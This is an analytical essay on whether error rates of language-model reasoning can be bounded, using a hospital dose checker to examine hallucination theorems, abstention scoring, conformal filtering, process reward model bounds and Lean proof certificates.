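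The theorem assumes training data without errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect real data to make things worse. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the result, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as whatever the source documents could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper avoids this by separating valid texts from errors directly.

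Neither version supports the strong conclusion. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", and give the counterexample of a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system is badly calibrated as a model of language, so the inequality is consistent with it making no errors. Reinforcement learning also tends to worsen calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated before it and less so afterwards. The theorem therefore sets no firm minimum error rate for reasoning models, and it sets no maximum.

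A model that is allowed to abstain has to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, rather than avoid every error. Most tests discourage abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing is always the better choice. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. An outcome reward of 1 or 0 creates the same incentive in training.

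Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it should abstain.

A system can meet any bound on wrong answers by always abstaining, so the bound needs to be reported with how often the system answers. If the dose checker abstained on 30% of 1,000 prescriptions a day, a pharmacist who spent a minute on each of those 300 would need five hours. The bound also depends on the model abstaining when its answer would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

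### The comparison with human experts

A natural objection is that hospitals rely on pharmacists, even though no one can prove a limit on a pharmacist's error rate either. People also bluff, as Kalai and colleagues note of students in exams. Human raters averaged only 90.8% on Google DeepMind's exam of easy questions. It seems inconsistent for a hospital to require a proven limit from a machine but not from people.

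The usual reply is that hospitals have other protections against human error. Hospitals know from long experience when people tend to make mistakes, such as when they are tired or two drugs have similar names, and can design procedures around this. Language models' errors can be harder to anticipate. In the million-move Tower of Hanoi, a few steps were much harder for the model than the rest, for no apparent reason.

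Legal liability is a weaker part of the reply. It gives people a reason to be careful, but companies can also be liable for their models. Xu and colleagues cite the case of an airline held liable for its chatbot's bad advice to a passenger.

Independent review is the strongest part. If two pharmacists each miss 1% of bad prescriptions, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same one only once in 10,000. For two checkers with error rate p and correlation ρ, the chance that both fail is

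p² + ρp(1 − p).

If ρ is 0.39, the average correlation in the earlier study of nine models used as judges, both would miss about one bad prescription in 250, which is 40 times as many as if their errors were independent. Two copies of a single model may do worse. If the model always picks the wrong entry for premature infants, the second copy will approve the first one's mistake, and the same will happen at every other hospital that bought the model.

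Human reviewers aren't fully independent either. They learn from the same textbooks, and a pharmacist who sees a colleague's signature may check less carefully. The difference is one of degree, and a hospital could reduce it by having a person or a different kind of program review the model's verdicts.

### When a measured rate is enough

Another objection is that a low measured error rate is enough for many uses. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, since they allow a safety case to rest on empirical evidence, theory or both. In their example, an autonomous car drives a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, and they infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This inference is optimistic, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. By the rule of three, the test supports a limit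 of about three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the result may stop holding if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars.

They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The 0.4% figure is a measured rate, so the comparison supports better theory more clearly than a demand for proof.

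Insisting on proof could lead to deaths. Suppose hospital staff misjudge 2% of prescriptions and a well-tested checker would misjudge 0.5%. At 1,000 prescriptions a day, each year spent waiting for a proof would lead to about 5,500 more misjudged prescriptions. The wait could be long, because *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey that favours formal guarantees, still lists translating requirements, the resources verification needs, and scaling it up as unsolved problems. Some advocates have therefore shifted their emphasis. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods* (2025) dropped the term "guaranteed safe AI" from its name, partly because "guarantee" doesn't suggest several imperfect layers of defence.

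This is a good objection to requiring a proof for every use, but it assumes the 0.5% error rate holds for the hospital's own patients. If the figure came from another hospital or an earlier version of the model, the checker might be worse than the staff it replaces. Before switching, the hospital therefore needs a justified upper limit below 2% on the checker's error rate. This requirement is much weaker than a proof about every prescription, and a test on a few hundred of the hospital's own prescriptions could meet it.

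## What error bounds can be proved, and on what assumptions?

The hospital can put an upper limit on the dose checker's error rate by testing it on a few hundred of the hospital's own prescriptions, but the limit no longer holds once the vendor changes the model. Some researchers looking for more firmly grounded bounds have proved theorems about chain-of-thought prompting and process reward models. Others accept that the two methods set no limit on their own, and add a statistical filter or a proof checker. The hospital can use a bound only if it guarantees that wrong verdicts are rare and rests on assumptions that someone can check.

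### Inferring the task from worked examples

When a prompt contains worked examples, the model has to infer the user's intended task from them. *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the task of doubling a country's telephone code. The prompt shows that the United States has code 1, so the answer is 2, and then asks about Japan, where the steps should be 81 and 162. A single example isn't enough to identify the task, because squaring the code and adding one also gives 2 for the United States.

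Hu and colleagues assume that each training document contains examples of one task, drawn at random from a set of possible tasks. They prove that a perfectly trained model would then respond to a prompt with a Bayesian average, weighting the answer for each task by that task's probability given the examples in the prompt. A real model's error consists of a prompting error, which comes from remaining uncertainty about the task, and a pretraining error, which comes from imperfect training.

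With n examples in the prompt, the prompting error is at most a constant times

H × b × M × e^(−λn) / (δ × √q).

Here H is the number of steps in each example, M is the number of other tasks the examples could be mistaken for, and q is the probability of the right task in the training data. The model's log-probabilities differ from the true ones by at most b, and δ is the probability that an unlucky draw of examples makes the bound fail. The most important quantity, λ, measures how well one example separates the right task from its closest rival. Each example multiplies the evidence against a wrong task, so the bound falls exponentially with the number of examples. With λ at 0.5, 20 examples shrink it by a factor of about 22,000. If two tasks produce almost identical examples, λ is close to zero and extra examples hardly help.

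More examples don't reduce the pretraining error. The number of training documents the theorem requires grows with the fourth power of the precision and of 1/q, where q is the task's share of those documents. Halving the target error therefore takes 16 times as many documents, and a task that makes up one document in a million needs 10^24 times as many as a task that makes up all of them. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

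The theorem bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers is from the one the task would produce, rather than an error rate. By a standard inequality, a divergence of D changes the probability of any outcome by at most √(D/2). A divergence of 0.0002 therefore adds at most one percentage point to the chance of a wrong answer, on top of the chance already present in the reference distribution. The version of the theorem that includes training assumes that every possible next step, including a wrong one, always has at least some minimum probability, so a model with zero divergence could still write the wrong dose.

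The theorem also leaves its constant unspecified and uses quantities, such as λ and q, that nobody can measure for a commercial model and a real task. It explains why good examples help, but the hospital can't use it to calculate a numerical error bound.

Hu and colleagues also prove that a perfectly trained model does at least as well, averaged over tasks, when its examples include the reasoning steps. On a single task, however, including steps can lower accuracy. They gave GPT-4 equations such as "Paris + Beijing = 118", in which each city stands for its longitude. With ten examples and no steps, it got 59.5% of 200 new equations right. Steps that gave the longitudes raised this to 81.5%, but steps that gave true but irrelevant facts about the cities' populations lowered it to 2.5%. Hu and colleagues bound the error of voting as well, assuming that the right answer is the most likely one.

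### Bounding the error of a step scorer

*VeriBound* applies a similar kind of theory to process supervision. It concerns PRMs that learn from steps labelled by formal tools, such as the logic solver Z3, and then score steps in ordinary mathematics or general reasoning. The PRM's average error on the new tasks is at most the sum of

- its error on the training data,
- the share of training labels that are wrong,
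- D + 2DL, where D is the distance between the two kinds of task and L measures how sharply the PRM's score can change between similar steps,
- terms that shrink as the training set grows.

D is the largest difference between how often any type of step occurs among the training steps and among the new steps. If 40% of the training steps are pure logic and only 10% of the new steps are, D is at least 0.30. The error bound for a PRM with a 5% training error and 2% wrong labels is then at least 37%, even if L is zero and the training set is unlimited.

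The reported figures are lower than this. With perfect labels, *VeriBound* gives a bound of 15.2% and a measured error of 7.8%. When a fifth of the labels are wrong, the figures are 32.0% and 11.9%, and at a distance of 0.30 they are 25.2% and 10.3%. The 25.2% bound can't come from the theorem, because the distance D alone contributes 30%. The measured errors are doubtful too. At a distance of 0.05, the paper lists a bound of 16.8% and a measured error of 8.2%, but it also gives the PRM's accuracy in that setting as 78.6%, which would mean an error of 21.4%, above the bound.

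Even a correct 15% bound would be too loose for the hospital. If every solution has ten steps, a PRM could misjudge one step in every solution and still have an average error of only 10%. Another theorem in *VeriBound* converts the step error into a bound on choosing the best of several solutions. Its formula has no term for the number of steps in a solution, although the PRM could make an error at each one. The hospital would also have to know D for its own prescriptions, which is hard to measure for text because almost every step is worded differently.

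### Scoring the soundness of a chain

The theorem for ARES, the method of You and colleagues, bounds only the sampling error in the method's scores, not the errors of the entailment model used to compute them.

ARES is good at catching errors that spread. In one test, the rules allow moves from H3 to AZ and from SG to C6, but not from AZ to SG. The reasoning chain moves from AZ to SG anyway, then correctly derives C6 from SG. A language model that judged the whole chain at once caught the forbidden move but accepted the next step because it follows a real rule. ARES rejected that step too, because it had already discarded SG. On artificial chains of this kind with up to 50 steps, ARES kept a macro-F1 of at least 89%, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%.

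You and colleagues also varied the number of repetitions, and their results suggest that the theorem has little to do with accuracy. For a chain of ten steps, 265 repetitions keep every score within 0.1 of its limiting value, at 90% confidence. With 17 repetitions the margin is 0.4, which is close to useless for a score between 0 and 1. Yet using 17 instead of 265 lowered macro-F1 only from 0.640 to 0.595 on one benchmark and from 0.708 to 0.687 on another, so most of the mistakes must come from the entailment model.

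### Deleting claims to reach a target

Conformal prediction bounds the probability of error without assuming that any model is accurate. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses it to delete doubtful claims from a model's answers until the chance that any false claim remains is below a chosen target.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 past questions with answers that experts have checked, and wants at most 5% of filtered answers to contain a false claim. The procedure is as follows:

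1. Have the model answer each question, and split each answer into separate claims.
2. Give every claim a confidence score between 0 and 1.
3. For each question, find the lowest cut-off that would delete every false claim. If the most confident false claim has a score of 0.70, the cut-off is just above 0.70.
4. Sort the 1,000 cut-offs and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, where n is the number of questions, α is the target and the brackets mean rounding up. Here 1,001 × 0.95 is 950.95, so the threshold is the 951st smallest cut-off.
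5. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores below the threshold.

If the threshold turns out to be 0.83, the filter might keep "the child weighs 10 kg", which scores 0.98, and delete "dialysis doesn't change the dose", which scores 0.64.

The proof assumes that the new question and the 1,000 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,001 is equally likely. The new question's own cut-off is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001. The filter works whenever that cut-off is no higher than the 951st smallest of the old ones. This happens with a probability of at least 951/1,001, or just over 95%.

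This argument holds whatever the quality of the confidence scores. If they are worthless, many false claims will have high scores, so the threshold will rise and the filter will delete most of each answer. As with a model that can abstain, the hospital also needs to know how much useful text is left.

The 5% is an average over possible sets of calibration questions, and the hospital has only one set. If it sets its threshold by the usual formula, at the 951st smallest cut-off, the true error rate will be between about 3.7% and 6.4% in 19 cases out of 20. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, it should use the 962nd smallest instead. Stricter targets need more questions. With 1,000, the lowest possible target is about 0.1%, because anything lower would require a cut-off higher than any in the list.

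The guarantee, like a bound from testing, fails when the questions change. If a false claim survives the filter in 40% of answers about premature infants, and a new ward makes such questions a fifth of the total, the error rate will be at least 8%. The filter still uses 0.83 and its output looks the same, so the hospital would learn of the change only by having experts check new answers. The guarantee can also fail without any new patients if staff begin to consult the system only on hard cases.

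Filtering is also harder when claims depend on one another, as they do in reasoning. In the earlier calculation of 7 × 26, a filter might delete the line 7 × 6 = 42 and keep 140 + 42 = 182. Every remaining line is true, but none of them shows where the 42 came from. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) uses a graph of which claims follow from which, and keeps a claim only if the claims it depends on are also kept. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this method assumes access to the true dependencies, which may be unavailable. For the dose checker, someone would have to establish that the recommended dose depends on kidney function as well as weight.

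### Why calibrated confidence isn't a bound

A model's confidence in an answer does not guarantee that the answer is right. In *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought*, Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues treat the correctness of each step as unobserved and use the scores of all the steps to estimate the probability that each one is right. An early error lowers the estimate for every later step. On two sets of mathematics problems, the method cut the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 76% compared with the best simple alternative.

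Good calibration doesn't make errors rare. A dose checker that reports 90% confidence in every verdict and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it misjudges one prescription in ten. With a checker whose confidence varies, a hospital could act only on verdicts with at least 99% confidence, but those verdicts can be much less accurate than reported even when the average gap between confidence and accuracy is small. If they make up 5% of all verdicts and only 79% of them are right, they add only about one percentage point to the average gap.

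Such an estimate can still be useful as the confidence score in a conformal filter. The bound would then come from the calibration questions, and a better score would let the filter keep more of each answer.

### What a proof checker certifies

All the bounds so far allow some wrong answers. A proof checker can rule out error in a single answer if that answer is a proof in a formal language.

In programming, a type describes what kind of thing a value is, such as a whole number or a piece of text. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a program that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks a proof by confirming that each part has the right type. According to the trade publication SiliconANGLE (2026), a proof either compiles or it does not.

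The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a mathematician, a reasoning model or a random generator wrote it, so the writer's error rate doesn't affect the guarantee. If a model fails in 999 of 1,000 attempts, the kernel rejects those 999, and the remaining proof is as sound as any other it accepts. Process supervision with a learned scorer can push the model towards whatever the scorer wrongly accepts, but no amount of training against the kernel can make a false theorem provable unless the model finds a bug in the kernel.

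The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is the most striking example. It concerns puzzles whose constraints each link two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture states that when each unknown has enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which 99% of the constraints can hold at once from puzzles in which at most 1% can. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a huge family of problems that have no known fast method. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat* (2026) gives a looser version, that the problem can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable.

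On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of a conjecture that one of its models had found, along with a version for Lean. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the proofs in the release. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, found the paper almost unreadable without help from AI. The Lean certificate still establishes the theorem, because Lean's kernel checks only the formal proof. A pharmacist reading a chain of thought, however, needs it to be clear and complete.

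The certificate covers only that theorem. Aaronson counts 372 results in the release, only some of which have Lean proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Huxiu's Chinese news article *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts, and that a day later OpenAI withdrew three because of sign errors and corrected another 14. The kernel would reject a formal proof with a sign error in one of its steps, but it would accept a valid proof of a statement that itself contains a sign error.

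### Proving the wrong statement

The remaining danger, which Miranda raised, is a valid proof of the wrong statement. SiliconANGLE wrote about an earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026, that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem.

Small details of a formal language can make a statement meaningless. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 100 − 500 is 0. Suppose someone expresses "the dose doesn't exceed the maximum" as "the maximum minus the dose is at least zero", with both amounts as natural numbers. This is true for every dose, so Lean will accept a proof that 500 mg is safe when the maximum is 100 mg.

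In mathematics, this check can be short. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the August release lists twelve main results, each with its exact formal statement and the axioms behind it. To check the translation, a reader can read those twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The reader also has to check the definitions that the statements use, since a theorem about "games" may not mean what it appears to mean if "game" is defined wrongly. The list of axioms lets the reader confirm that the file doesn't assume what it is supposed to prove. Readers can also run the release through a second, independent kernel to guard against bugs in the first.

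Expert mathematicians can give twelve statements their full attention, but a hospital with 1,000 prescriptions a day would want a model to translate them into a formal language. In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested how this kind of translation affects accuracy. They gave five models questions from four sets of reasoning problems, and compared the models' answers in words with the answers Z3 worked out from the models' translations. Translation raised one model's accuracy by 34.8% on ProofWriter, whose problems are close to formal logic. In the worst case, it lowered accuracy by 44.5% on FOLIO, a set of logic questions in more natural English.

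Whether the 44.5% fall in accuracy is relative or in percentage points, accuracy afterwards was at most 55.5%, which means at least 44.5% of the answers were wrong. Z3 applies the rules of logic correctly, so nearly all of those errors must come from the model's formal translations, apart from any questions with a wrong answer in the dataset. The share of bad translations may be even higher, because a bad translation can lead to the right answer by luck. The models date from early 2025, and current ones probably translate better, but the result shows that using a sound solver can make a system much less accurate.

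Some errors arise because the English is ambiguous. Ganguly and colleagues give the example "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed." It may mean that everyone who works hard at either subject will succeed, or that everyone who studies math will succeed, as will everyone who studies physics and works hard. Both readings can be written as valid formulas, so a solver will accept either. When the researchers had models translate such sentences into formulas repeatedly, the translations varied, and they treated this variation as a warning sign. Combining several such signs and declining to answer the most doubtful questions cut errors by between 14% and 100%, depending on the task. A common measure of uncertainty based on token probabilities didn't reliably identify the errors.

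This is again a measured improvement, and like voting, it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Formal checks during reasoning and training

Some researchers put formal checks inside the chain of thought so that they don't have to translate a whole problem into Lean. In *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, Perrier (2025) had GPT-5 write its solutions to GSM8K word problems as small typed programs. The type system covers numbers and simple units, so a program may add dollars to dollars but not to a count of objects.

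Of the solutions that passed the strict version of the check, 91.6% were right (471 of 514), compared with 42.4% of those that failed. Passing is informative, but it doesn't guarantee a right answer, because the check allows up to a fifth of the steps to fail their preconditions and a type system this simple can't detect most wrong plans. In the cafeteria problem from the first chain-of-thought paper, the right calculation is 23 − 20 + 6 apples, but 23 + 20 + 6 apples also has consistent units.

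With three attempts per question, at least one solution passed for 112 of the 199 questions, or 56.3%. Perrier's system answered only these, and its overall accuracy of 54.3% means it got 108 of them right. Four errors in 112 would support an upper limit of about 8% on the error rate for similar questions, at 95% confidence. That limit comes from counting errors on a test, while the types help by selecting which questions the system should answer.

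Cao and colleagues trained two models to consult a solver as they reason. The larger one averaged 58.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 51.3% for the best rival of the same size, but it still got 18.6% of MATH-500 problems wrong.

The training reward is part of the reason no bound follows. Its "logical correctness" component only compares the final answer with the known one. Another component penalises badly formed output and too many calls to the solver. A solution whose formal steps misstate the problem can therefore earn the full reward if its answer is right, as with any outcome reward.

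Checking everything also made the model less accurate in mathematics. At first, Cao and colleagues required an explicit verdict of proved or disproved after each part of the reasoning. The model then stopped doing sums directly. To add A and B, it would guess the total C and use the solver to confirm that A + B = C. The researchers got better results when they let the model calculate freely and kept formal checks for logical steps. This is a reasonable way to raise scores, but it lets unchecked calculations reach the answer, which a guarantee would have to rule out.

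### Tasks that resist formal statement

The Unique Games Conjecture can be stated in Lean because every term in it has an exact definition. Most questions that people ask a language model cannot be stated this precisely. For example, nobody can define in Lean what makes a letter tactful or a summary fair, and a proof that the text meets some weaker definition would guarantee only that it meets that definition.

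The dose checker falls in between. For the 10 kg toddler on dialysis, the literature supported 800 to 1,200 mg a day. A proof checker can certify that 900 mg lies in that range, but an ordinary program can do so just as well. Neither can establish the child's weight or the right range for this dialysis machine, so a formal proof has to assume both. A fuller formal model of how the body clears the drug would replace some of these assumptions with others, and experiments would still have to show that the model fits real patients.

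The hospital has to use statistics to bound errors in the premises. Suppose tests on its own patients show that the recorded weight is seriously wrong in at most 0.5% of cases and that the model picks the wrong handbook entry in at most 2%. If a program checks everything after that, the verdict is wrong in at most 2.5% of cases, whether or not the two kinds of error are independent. A proof checker can eliminate errors in the calculation, but lowering the 2.5% bound requires better scales or a better way to choose the entry.
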